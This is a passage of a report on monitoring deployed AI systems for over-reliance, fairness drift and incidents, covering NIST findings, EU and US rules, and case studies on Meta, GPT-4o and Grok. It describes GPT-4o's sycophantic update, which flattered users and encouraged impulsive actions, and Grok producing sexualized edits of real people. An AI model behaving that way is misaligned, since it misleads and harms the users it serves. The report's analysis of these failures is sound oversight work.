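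People also describe their own checking habits inaccurately. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that some participants who said they verified everything had accepted AI summaries uncritically. Mandatory checks don't always make people cautious. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a literature review system with mandatory checkpoints. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants still reported high trust in unchecked summaries.

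Surveys of current users have another bias, because the people who trusted a system least may have left. If 70 of 100 users trust a product and 20 of the other 30 leave, the share who trust it rises from 70 percent to 87.5 percent without anyone changing their mind. Surveys of the general public avoid this bias, but news about one company's product can change people's answers about AI in general.

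One remedy is to link what people say with what they do. Ibrahim and colleagues point to research that paired millions of ChatGPT conversation logs with surveys of the same users over time. A company could do this on a smaller scale with users who agree to it.

### What to log

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use. For decisions with a right answer, though, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* offers a workable model. The study recorded each clinician's first diagnosis, the AI's recommendation and the final diagnosis, then compared them with the correct one. Clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of these cases (79 percent) and were then right 96 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent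 when they rejected it. More resistance would probably have led to more mistakes, even though the acceptance rate alone might have suggested over-reliance.

A live system needs a similar record, along with signs that people have lost confidence in it.

| What to record | What to compare it with | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | The correct outcome | Whether users reject wrong recommendations or right ones |
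| A random sample of accepted recommendations | The correct outcome | Errors that users let through |
| Complaints | The cases they concern | Problems that no existing measure covers |
| Appeals | How many succeed, and how many people knew they could appeal | Wrong decisions that reached someone |
| Abandonment | How well people do without the system | Whether those who left were right to leave |

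Overrides are a good place to start because there are relatively few of them. In the earlier example, users overrode the tool 115 times in each month. They were right 70 times in month one (61 percent) and 25 times in month six (22 percent), a change far too large to be chance. If the organization instead checked 100 of the accepted recommendations, it would expect to find about three errors in month one and eight or nine in month six, a difference that could easily be chance.

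Even the share of overrides that are justified can fall because the tool has improved. If 950 of its 1,000 recommendations were right and users judged them as well as in month one, the share would drop from 61 to 42 percent. The sample of accepted recommendations shows that the tool has improved, and planted errors measure users' vigilance directly. The owner would have had to act in month one under the harm register's trigger of 80 percent, because users caught only 70 percent of the errors.

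Many chatbot conversations have no correct outcome to check. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five patterns of user behaviour that accompany over-reliance and describes them as a first step towards detecting it in real time. These patterns could help staff choose which conversations to study, but they don't prove that a user was misled.

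The agency should split all of these records by group, because human review can create a fairness gap that the tool does not have. If the benefits tool wrongly flags 100 eligible people in each group, and caseworkers catch 70 of the mistakes in group A but only 40 in group B, twice as many people in B lose their payments. The agency should also compare new and experienced caseworkers. Few appeals from group B wouldn't be reassuring if its members were less likely to know they could appeal.

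### When falling trust is the right response

A lower acceptance rate can mean that users have become better at their job. If users in the earlier example went from accepting 855 right and 30 wrong recommendations to accepting 850 right and 10 wrong ones, acceptance would fall from 88.5 to 86 percent while correct decisions rose from 925 to 940.

Trust should also fall when a system gets worse. After the resettlement programme begins, caseworkers might start rejecting more flags on applications with foreign documents, perhaps weeks before the statistical monitor raises an alarm. A campaign to rebuild their confidence would then suppress a useful warning. The agency should first check the newly rejected flags. If most are wrong, the agency needs to repair or restrict the tool. If most are right, it can look for obstacles like those Penda found, such as slow alerts and poor explanations.

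Stable trust is poor evidence that a system is fair, because users won't always report problems. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) examined how people respond to different chatbot errors. After the chatbot invented facts, about 18 percent of responses expressed a loss of trust. After a biased answer, 40 percent called the error minor.

Rising trust can be misleading too. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion, and OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users (described later). A provider that pursues higher trust ratings for their own sake may reward flattery.

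## What practitioners report and what the law requires

Random samples, planted errors and records split by group all take staff time, and some need data that another organization holds. In 2025 the US standards institute NIST asked people who build, use and evaluate AI systems what stops them from monitoring well. The European Union has made monitoring a legal duty for many systems, but it has postponed much of the law.

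### How NIST studied the problem

Rao and colleagues described the six categories of monitoring above in a report for NIST, but their main aim was to record what practitioners find difficult. They began with 23 papers, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 attendees from federal agencies, one had 26 invited experts from universities, civil society and industry, and one had 157 people from a NIST consortium on AI. (The report gives a total of over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into themes. They did the same with excerpts from the literature, which had grown to 87 papers.

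The organizers took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the quotations are near-verbatim, and all are anonymous. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, and some chose more than one role, so people who run live systems were probably a minority. The report gives no figures for how often the two reviewers agreed or how many participants raised each obstacle.

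The study is therefore good evidence that certain obstacles exist, but it does not show how common they are or how many organizations check live systems for bias. The 35 interviews on US lending described earlier have the same limit. Estimating these numbers would take a survey of ordinary organizations, including those with no interest in the subject. Asking managers when they last compared error rates by group would reveal more than asking "Do you monitor for bias?", since a manager could honestly answer yes to that after a single test before launch.

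### What gets in the way

Participants generally described a lack of trusted standards. Some didn't know what to measure, and others didn't know whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on sale. One said teams calculate metrics differently for each use, which makes it hard to build a shared monitoring platform. A paper that Rao and colleagues cite found that international standards and EU law define "AI system" differently.

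Some of this variety is unavoidable, because a false-positive rate matters a great deal for the benefits tool and hardly at all for a chatbot that drafts letters. Another cited paper suggests that useful methods may already exist in research that uses different terms. CUSUM, a quality-control method from the 1950s, is an example. Participants also asked for baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would prompt a review. A team can set these for its own system without waiting for a standard, as the harm register does with its triggers.

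Getting information from other organizations is harder. A model's developer doesn't know what people use it for unless the organization that deploys it finds out and tells them. The deployer usually can't examine the training data, which can matter a lot. In one exercise that the report cites, several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and the company may have promised business customers not to share the rest. Employers also know little about what their staff do with AI through personal accounts.

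Several participants mentioned cost, especially for human reviewers and for AI agents that work on long tasks. Qualified staff are hard to find, and one participant warned that an organization without them could develop blind spots and become overconfident. Another described waiting months for approval of field studies that were exempt from the usual rules on research with people.

Good design can reduce some of this work. The weighted sample described earlier let the benefits agency check 35 unflagged eligible people in group B instead of 1,750. If each check takes two hours, that is 70 hours of work instead of 3,500. The estimate is less precise. Somebody also has to know how to calculate it, so the shortage of experts may be a bigger obstacle than the checking.

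Competitive pressure can discourage monitoring, and this is difficult to fix through design. One participant said customers have to want monitoring, or they have no reason to pay for it. Others noted that companies have little incentive to report incidents and some incentive to hide them. A company that looks for bias may find a problem it has to fix and perhaps disclose, while a competitor that never looks can truthfully say it knows of none. Voluntary monitoring is likely to be weakest where these incentives matter most, which is a good argument for making it compulsory.

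Participants were also unsure what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. They asked who could act on a finding and who was responsible for fixing the problem. This is probably the easiest obstacle to remove, because the team only has to decide at the kickoff who is responsible for each harm and what that person is authorized to do, which takes no new research.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and security a smaller share. Participants wanted to know how users' behaviour changed over time and who the users were, since the stakes change if they are children or doctors. They doubted that pop-up surveys would help, because most people ignore them and those who answer tend to be unhappy. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. The comparison is rough, since it sets a count of statements against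 a count of papers with at least one relevant excerpt. But the suggestion is plausible, because researchers can test many attacks in a laboratory, while studying users' habits may require months of access to a real workplace.

### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include hiring, education, law enforcement and deciding who gets essential services, and it would cover the benefits tool if the agency were in the EU. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market or into service under their own name, from deployers, who use it. An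 agency that builds and uses its own tool is both a provider and a deployer.

Four of the Act's articles come close to requiring a kickoff and a monitoring plan:

- Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must keep this assessment up to date with what monitoring reveals.
- Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess, before first use, which groups the system could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs.
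- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan.
- Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

A harm register would supply much of the material for the first three. It also includes a numerical threshold at which somebody must act, which Article 27 does not require.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. The workshop participants had also run into this lack of standards.

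| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Providers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems | 2 December 2027, for listed uses only |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Providers | 2 August 2026 on paper |
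| Serious-incident reporting (Article 73) | Providers | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The last two dates are misleading because the regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, though not the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73. The regulation also exempts systems already in use when those rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Hardly any provider, it seems, has an enforceable duty under either article in December 2026. Neither the regulation nor the European Commission's *Article 73*, the official online text, states this outright, so a cautious provider might prepare to report anyway.

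Public authorities get a different exemption. If the benefits agency launches its tool in March 2027 and doesn't change the design, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, but if it launches in January 2028, it must comply from the first day. The 2030 deadline probably doesn't cover new systems, because it appears in the regulation's paragraph on systems already in use, although Cooley lists it as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities in general.

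This exemption could discourage repairs. Suppose the agency finds in 2028 that its tool wrongly flags too many people in group B, and that the best remedy is a redesign. If the redesign is significant, the full set of duties could apply more than two years sooner than if the agency left the flaw in place. The regulation doesn't specify whether a smaller repair, such as recalibrating the scores, would count as a significant change.

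Guidance on monitoring will also arrive late. The Commission must publish it, with a template for the monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need a plan. The regulation removed the Commission's power to make a template binding, partly to let providers adapt their monitoring to their own organization. This is sensible because monitoring depends so much on how a system is used, but it also lets providers write plans that measure very little.

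### Reporting a serious incident

Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and a serious incident. It must do so within 15 days of when it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover discrimination. The first report can be incomplete. After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will generally report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

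These time limits suit a sudden failure better than fairness drift. If the benefits agency's monitor raises an alarm in week 4 and investigators confirm in week 12 that group B's false-positive rate has risen from 10 to 14 percent, it isn't clear when the agency became aware of an incident, or whether this is one. An alarm alone may be false, and lawyers would have to assess whether the confirmed gap breaks discrimination law. The agency should decide at the kickoff which finding will start the reporting period and who will write the report.

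The reporting clock also never starts if a provider doesn't notice a problem. An agency that doesn't compare error rates by group can't become aware of a gap between them. Article 72 should prevent this by requiring providers to monitor their systems, so weak monitoring plans would undermine the reporting duty too.

Under Article 73, a provider must also tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could hinder a later evaluation of the causes. Providers therefore have good reason to save an exact copy of the faulty version and its logs before a rollback.

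Some authorities will probably not be ready to receive these reports. The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025. By about the end of July 2026, it had not issued the final version, which was due in August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Only five of the 27 member states had fully notified the Commission of their contact points: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania.

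### US federal agencies

Rao and colleagues cite memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget for the monitoring requirements on U.S. federal agencies. The April 2025 memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems and assess their impact before use, monitor them for poor performance and harm, train the people who operate them, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The deadline to comply was April 2026. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

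A federal version of the benefits agency would therefore already have duties that its European counterpart may not have until 2030. But the memorandum is an executive branch instruction to its own agencies, so it doesn't apply to private hospitals or employers, and a later administration can replace it, as this one replaced a memorandum from 2024. Compliance also depends on expertise, and one author whom Rao and colleagues cite warns that many agencies lack critical capacity to oversee algorithms.

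### Hospitals: dividing the work with a vendor

When a hospital buys a model to predict readmissions, neither the hospital nor the vendor can monitor it properly alone. The vendor knows when it changed the model and can compare many hospitals, while the hospital knows which patients its staff use the model on and what happens to them.

Suppose a vendor's update raises a model's false-positive rate for Black patients from 10 to 12 percent. If a hospital checks 200 of these patients, its estimate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so the rise would look like noise. If 25 such hospitals pool their results, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and the rise is clear. But pooling can hide a local failure. If the rate jumps to 30 percent at one hospital and stays at 10 percent at the other 24, the pooled rate rises by less than one point.

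Local knowledge also helps explain changes in a model's measured performance. Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model, described earlier, seemed to get much worse after the hospital began using it on a broader group of patients. An outside vendor who saw only the overall figures might have tried to repair a model that still worked about as well as before for the original patients.

A reasonable division of duties would look like this:

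| Task | Vendor | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Supplies error rates by patient group and a list of known failures | Runs the model silently on its own patients |
| Routine monitoring | Combines results from all hospitals | Records outcomes, including for a sample of patients the model did not flag |
| Updates | Gives notice and keeps the old version available | Compares both versions on recent cases before switching |
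| Change of use | States which patients the model suits | Tells the vendor before using it on others |
| Failure | Investigates and warns other hospitals | Restricts the model or switches it off, and informs the vendor |

A contract should cover each row, because a hospital has little power to demand data after it has bought the model. The EU's AI Act will require part of this division. A deployer of a high-risk system will have to monitor it according to the provider's instructions, tell the provider about serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. In the United States, regulators can approve some planned changes to medical devices in advance, as a later section describes.

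Checking for bias requires data that many hospitals hesitate to use. Since July 2026, European Union law has allowed providers and deployers of any AI system to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They may not share the sensitive data with anyone else, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Under this rule, a hospital couldn't send each patient's ethnicity to the vendor. It could calculate the error rates itself and send only the totals, provided the groups were large enough that nobody could identify a patient. If the hospital saved these totals every quarter, it would still have a record of fairness drift after deleting the underlying data.

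The legal duties also depend on the kind of AI system a hospital uses. Emergency triage is a listed use, so a public hospital will have to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment for a new triage system from December 2027. A diagnostic model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device doesn't require one. For such devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, while physical injuries are reported under the medical device rules. A missed pneumonia and a pattern of missing pneumonia more often in women could therefore be reported under different rules, even if they have the same cause.

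### What organizations can already do

In *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, a lawyer's commentary published before the postponement, Gauci (2026) concludes from the NIST report that there is a structural gap between what regulators expect and what is technically possible. The gap exists, but it varies by duty and type of system.

| What the rules demand | What practitioners report | What a team can do now |
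|---|---|---|
| Performance data throughout the system's life | Correct outcomes arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive | Fully check a small random sample |
| An up-to-date assessment of risks | Nobody agrees on baselines or thresholds | Set a trigger for each harm and review it after every alarm |
| Incident reports within days | Definitions are unclear, and there is no plan for anomalies | Name the person who decides, and prepare a draft report |
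| An assessment of which groups a system could harm | Teams know little about who uses a system | Consult affected people and record group sizes from the first day |

Gauci emphasizes that no standard method exists for detecting drift in systems whose output varies. This is a serious problem for chatbots, because there may be no correct answer to compare a reply with. But many of the uses that the EU lists involve decisions that somebody can check, such as whether an applicant was eligible. For these, the statistical methods are decades old, and the obstacles are mostly money, staff and access to data. NIST's focus on generative AI may therefore make compliance look harder than it is for systems like the benefits tool.

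Legislation can help with some of these obstacles more than others. A legal duty can give companies a reason to pay for monitoring when customers won't. It can also require vendors and deployers to exchange information, although privacy law will still limit what they share. It can't supply trained staff, and setting a deadline doesn't give companies a good way to measure how people's habits change as they use a chatbot.

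Organizations also have a practical reason to start collecting data before the Commission's template appears in September 2027. A team that starts now will have about a year's figures by the December deadline, while one that waits for the template will have only one quarter's, which is too little to tell a seasonal change from drift.

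## Case reports: systems corrected while in use

An agency with a year of figures split by group can tell when its tool has become less fair. Somebody then has to decide what to do, often before anyone knows the cause. The decision is quicker if the team agreed on its options before launch and prepared for each.

### A staged response

A staged response lists those options in order of severity.

| Step | When it fits | What to prepare before launch |
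|---|---|---|
| Confirm the signal | Almost always | Saved logs, a second person who can rerun the figures, and a deadline |
| Add human review | People can recognize the errors, and there are few enough to check | Trained reviewers with time to spare and the power to overrule the system |
| Adjust a threshold | The scores still rank cases well, but the cut-off is in the wrong place | Wrong flags and missed cases at each possible cut-off, for each group |
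| Restrict a feature or group of users | The harm comes from one identifiable part of the system | Separate switches for each part, and another way to serve the people affected |
| Roll back | An update caused the harm | A working copy of the earlier version, and a rehearsal |
| Pause | Nobody knows the cause, or milder steps have failed | A fallback process, staff who can still run it, and conditions for restarting |
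| Withdraw | The system can't do the job acceptably | A plan for contracts, records and past decisions |

A team can skip steps. If a chatbot is giving out people's home addresses, for example, the team should pause it first and confirm the details afterwards. The last column matters most, because an agency can't return to a version it has deleted or a manual process nobody remembers.

In the benefits example, the weekly CUSUM raised an alarm in the fourth week after the resettlement programme increased group B's false-positive rate. At that setting, a false alarm occurs about once in seven years, so if real changes happen every year or two, most alarms are genuine. The head of data science should therefore treat this one as probably real, but check for other explanations, such as a change in how staff record group membership.

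The existing checks are enough to find the likely cause. Four weeks of random checks cover about 800 eligible people in group B. The tool wrongly flagged 67 of the 240 with foreign documents (28 percent) and 45 of the other 560 (8 percent). The next table compares the options using invented but plausible success rates.

| Action on applications with foreign documents | Assumption | Eligible people in group B still wrongly flagged, per 1,000 |
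|---|---|---|
| None | | 140 |
| A second caseworker reviews each flag | Catches half of the wrong flags | 98 |
| Raise the cut-off | Wrong flags fall from 28 to 16 percent | 104 |
| Return to the old manual process | It wrongly picks out 10 percent | 86 |
| Roll back the model | The earlier version makes the same mistakes | 140 |

Rolling back would not help here because the change was in the applications, not the model. Raising the cut-off is quick, but the agency would miss more ineligible applicants, and lawyers would have to check a rule that treats foreign documents differently. A second review is the best first step because the agency can start it within days and drop it if the alarm is false. If investigators confirm the problem in week 12 and reviewers are missing too many errors, the agency can move these applications to the manual process while engineers repair the tool.

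The agency should keep measuring the tool's own error rate as well as the rate after review, because good reviewers can correct enough errors to hide that the tool is still getting worse. The agency also has to find the people the tool wrongly flagged before the alarm and release their money, since every action in the table helps only future applicants.

### Approving changes in advance

Repairs take longer when each one needs a regulator's approval. For medical devices, US law offers a way round this called a predetermined change control plan. Congress created the option in 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission. The plan has three parts:

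- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on data from additional hospitals.
- The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and what results a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol limits the risks.

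A company that sells a pneumonia model could, for example, get approval to recalibrate it every quarter, provided that sensitivity doesn't fall by more than 2 points for women or for men. A version that failed this test would not be released to patients. Separate limits for each group are useful because retraining can make a model less fair, as earlier sections showed.

The plan can cover only changes that someone anticipated, and the device has to keep its intended use. Because approval covers the method instead of each result, a manufacturer can follow the plan exactly and still release one bad update after another if the protocol's test is too weak to detect harm to a small group.

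The benefits agency could use the same idea without a regulator. At the kickoff, it could authorize the head of data science to add a second review immediately, or to move the cut-off within a fixed range after comparing both groups' error rates. Larger changes would still go to a committee. The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule that changes a provider planned and documented at the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

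### How much one case can prove

Organizations often judge a repair by whether the figures improved afterwards, which can be misleading. Suppose nothing is wrong with the benefits tool, but chance produces a weekly gap of 6 points. The agency brings in extra reviewers, and the next week's gap is close to zero, as it probably would have been without them. Because teams act when a figure is unusually bad, the figure tends to improve even if the action was useless. To tell whether the reviewers helped, the agency needs a comparison, such as a random share of cases handled the old way.

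Published cases are also unrepresentative. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found only 48 with a report tagged as a response. There was little or no formal response to many incidents in which a major technology company had both built and run the system. Companies that do respond may be under more pressure than others, or have an account that reflects better on them.

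A single case can show that something is possible, such as reversing an update for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. It can also disprove a general claim, such as that good test results guarantee a safe launch. It can't show how often an action works, or whether a different one would have worked better. The three cases below all involve large companies facing intense public criticism, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a small supplier finds a fault that has drawn little public attention.

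### Fairness: Meta's housing advertisements

On Facebook, an advertiser chooses an audience, such as adults in one city, and software run by Facebook's owner, Meta, decides which of those people see the advertisement. The group that sees it can be skewed by race or sex even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. The warnings about this skew came from journalists, civil-rights auditors and academics outside the company. ProPublica interviewed advertisers who were surprised to learn that they couldn't reach a diverse audience even when they tried.

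Complaints of discrimination in Facebook's advertising go back to 2016, according to Reuters (2022). A US housing official filed a formal complaint in August 2018, and the Justice Department sued in June 2022. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled immediately. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, whose terms are in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). Meta launched the system for housing advertisements in January 2023, more than four years after the formal complaint.

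The measure compares two distributions of impressions, meaning occasions when somebody is shown an advertisement. The eligible share is a group's share of all advertising impressions among people who fit the advertiser's criteria, over the past 30 days. The delivered share is the group's share of impressions for this particular advertisement. Then

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

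where the sum runs over all the groups. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 percent, but 40 percent of impressions go to men and 60 percent to women, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 percent. In other words, Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men. The calculation for race uses four categories, which Meta estimates from surnames and postal areas.

Advertisements compete in an automatic auction for each space on a user's screen, and Meta's VRS reduces variance by multiplying the advertiser's bid by a number that makes the advertisement more or less likely to win. The software predicts whether showing a user the advertisement would reduce the variance, using a summary of the user's activity but not their individual race or sex. Austin (2023) explains in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that measurement starts only after a large enough group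 has seen the advertisement, so VRS doesn't correct the earliest impressions.

Meta's engineers ran a two-week randomized test of the company's Variance Reduction System (VRS), described in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Compared with a control group, VRS cut the share of housing advertisements with a variance above 10 percent by 76 percent for sex and 54 percent for race. A version that could only raise bids cut it by 54 and 30 percent, so much of the improvement came from lowering bids.

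The settlement required a percentage of advertisements to stay within a variance limit and raised that percentage in stages. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, checked the results every four months. The table combines figures from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024) for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions.

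| Variance limit | January–April 2023: target | Result | May–August 2024: target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods. If it had missed them twice in a row, either side could have started a dispute procedure that might have ended in court.

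Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, so the match confirms only the arithmetic. Guidehouse also ran Meta's method on artificial data to study the random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy. Across 30 runs on the same data, the measured variance of one advertisement ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent. On average, the noise made delivery look less balanced than it was, so it probably didn't help Meta pass.

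In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested VRS without Meta's help. They bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with VRS on for one advertisement in each pair. To avoid breaking Meta's rules on housing, they used other advertisements, such as one for a hair product, and switched VRS on by labelling them as housing. VRS reduced variance by race from above 10 percent to below 10 percent in all 18 pairs used to measure it, and to below 5 percent in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already below 5 percent without VRS in 15 of the other 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

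The test was partly circular because Imana and colleagues couldn't obtain the eligible shares and instead estimated them by averaging the results of the advertisements with VRS on. Those advertisements were therefore likely to look close to the target. The results still show that VRS made delivery much more consistent, and the researchers could explain the estimated shares by the number of people in each group whose accounts Meta could match.

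The researchers also found a drawback that the official reports don't measure. With VRS, an advertisement reached about 10 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each 1,000 people cost about 12 percent more. For the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement in four of six pairs. This effect, called levelling down, fits Meta's finding that the system worked better when it could lower bids. The researchers also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than VRS did.

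The settlement's measure permits levelling down because it is based on shares of impressions. If 100 men each see an advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance can be zero. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* for counting the people reached instead, and notes that VRS does not account for disability, national origin or combinations such as race and sex.

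The targets also count every advertisement above the minimum size equally. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19 percent received 79 percent of the impressions. Meta could therefore meet an 81 percent target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers describe this as a loophole but have no evidence that Meta used it.

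Meta later extended VRS voluntarily to job and credit advertisements, without publishing any targets. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its impressions went to Black users. The share was 55 to 60 percent when they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, not far below the 60 to 65 percent without VRS. This was only one advertisement shown to three audiences, but it suggests that the legal targets made a difference.

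Court oversight was due to run until June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, shows no early end or extension. The settlement doesn't oblige Meta to keep VRS running after its term. The department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from late 2024, but the page was last updated in January 2025. The published record therefore gives good evidence that Meta met its targets up to August 2024. It doesn't show that more people in under-served groups saw housing advertisements, the concern that led to the lawsuit.

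### Trust: OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI corrected its GPT-4o update within days, partly because it still had the previous version. The update reached ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear, called sycophancy, can lead people to rely on a system for the wrong reasons.

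OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before launch measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

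The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of rating used in training. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to please people would also do well in the trial. The benefits agency would make a similar mistake if it trained its tool on caseworkers' decisions and then tested it by asking caseworkers whether they agreed with the flags.

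OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together caused the problem by weakening the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects. The lesson for other teams is to test the combined version even if every component has passed.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread user reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI also monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers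 wanted to avoid causing new faults.

Users therefore waited about three days for a partial fix and about five for a full one. That is fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a short delay could expose many of them. A slower rollout might have revealed the same problem while fewer people had the new version. The quick prompt change was a sensible interim step because it could take effect while engineers prepared the more laborious rollback.

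OpenAI then changed its review process. It said it would treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement instead of a number. It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, planned an optional early trial for users, and promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

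The rollback removed the faulty version, because OpenAI replaced it with one whose behaviour was already familiar. It is less clear how much this reduced sycophancy, because OpenAI's account contains no measurements of the model before, during and after the update, and describes the earlier version only as "more balanced". The new review process cannot be judged from this case either, because a promise to block future launches is tested only when another update is popular but harmful. A record of launches that OpenAI delayed because testers objected would be a useful follow-up.

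In harm-register terms, OpenAI had identified the harm but had no signal or trigger for it. The testers' comments gave some warning, but nobody had agreed beforehand how many should stop a launch. A team that relies on expert judgement could agree on a threshold at the kickoff. For example, if two of ten testers independently object to a model's behaviour, the team could require someone outside the product team to review the objection before release.

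### Misuse: Grok's image editing

The faults in GPT-4o came from its training, whereas much of the harm from Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, came from people using a feature to target others. Around Christmas 2025, the social network X made it easy to edit posted pictures with Grok. Users began replying to women's photographs, asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and it often posted the edited images publicly, including some of children.

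The women in the pictures, journalists and outside researchers reported the problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample of 20,000 images from Grok's output on X to estimate that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't examine the requests behind the images, so it couldn't establish which ones altered a real person's photograph without consent, and the 3 million figure is therefore not a count of victims.

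X first restricted the feature on January 9, 2026, about two weeks after its release, by allowing only paying subscribers to request images in replies to Grok's account. This may have deterred some people, since a payment can help identify them, but it did not change what Grok would produce. Free users could still reach image tools elsewhere, including in the separate Grok app.

On January 14, X announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal. The editing restriction addressed the harm directly and came within about three weeks of the feature's launch. If the team had built a separate switch for edits to photographs of real people, it could have turned those edits off on the first day and left the rest of the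 chatbot running.

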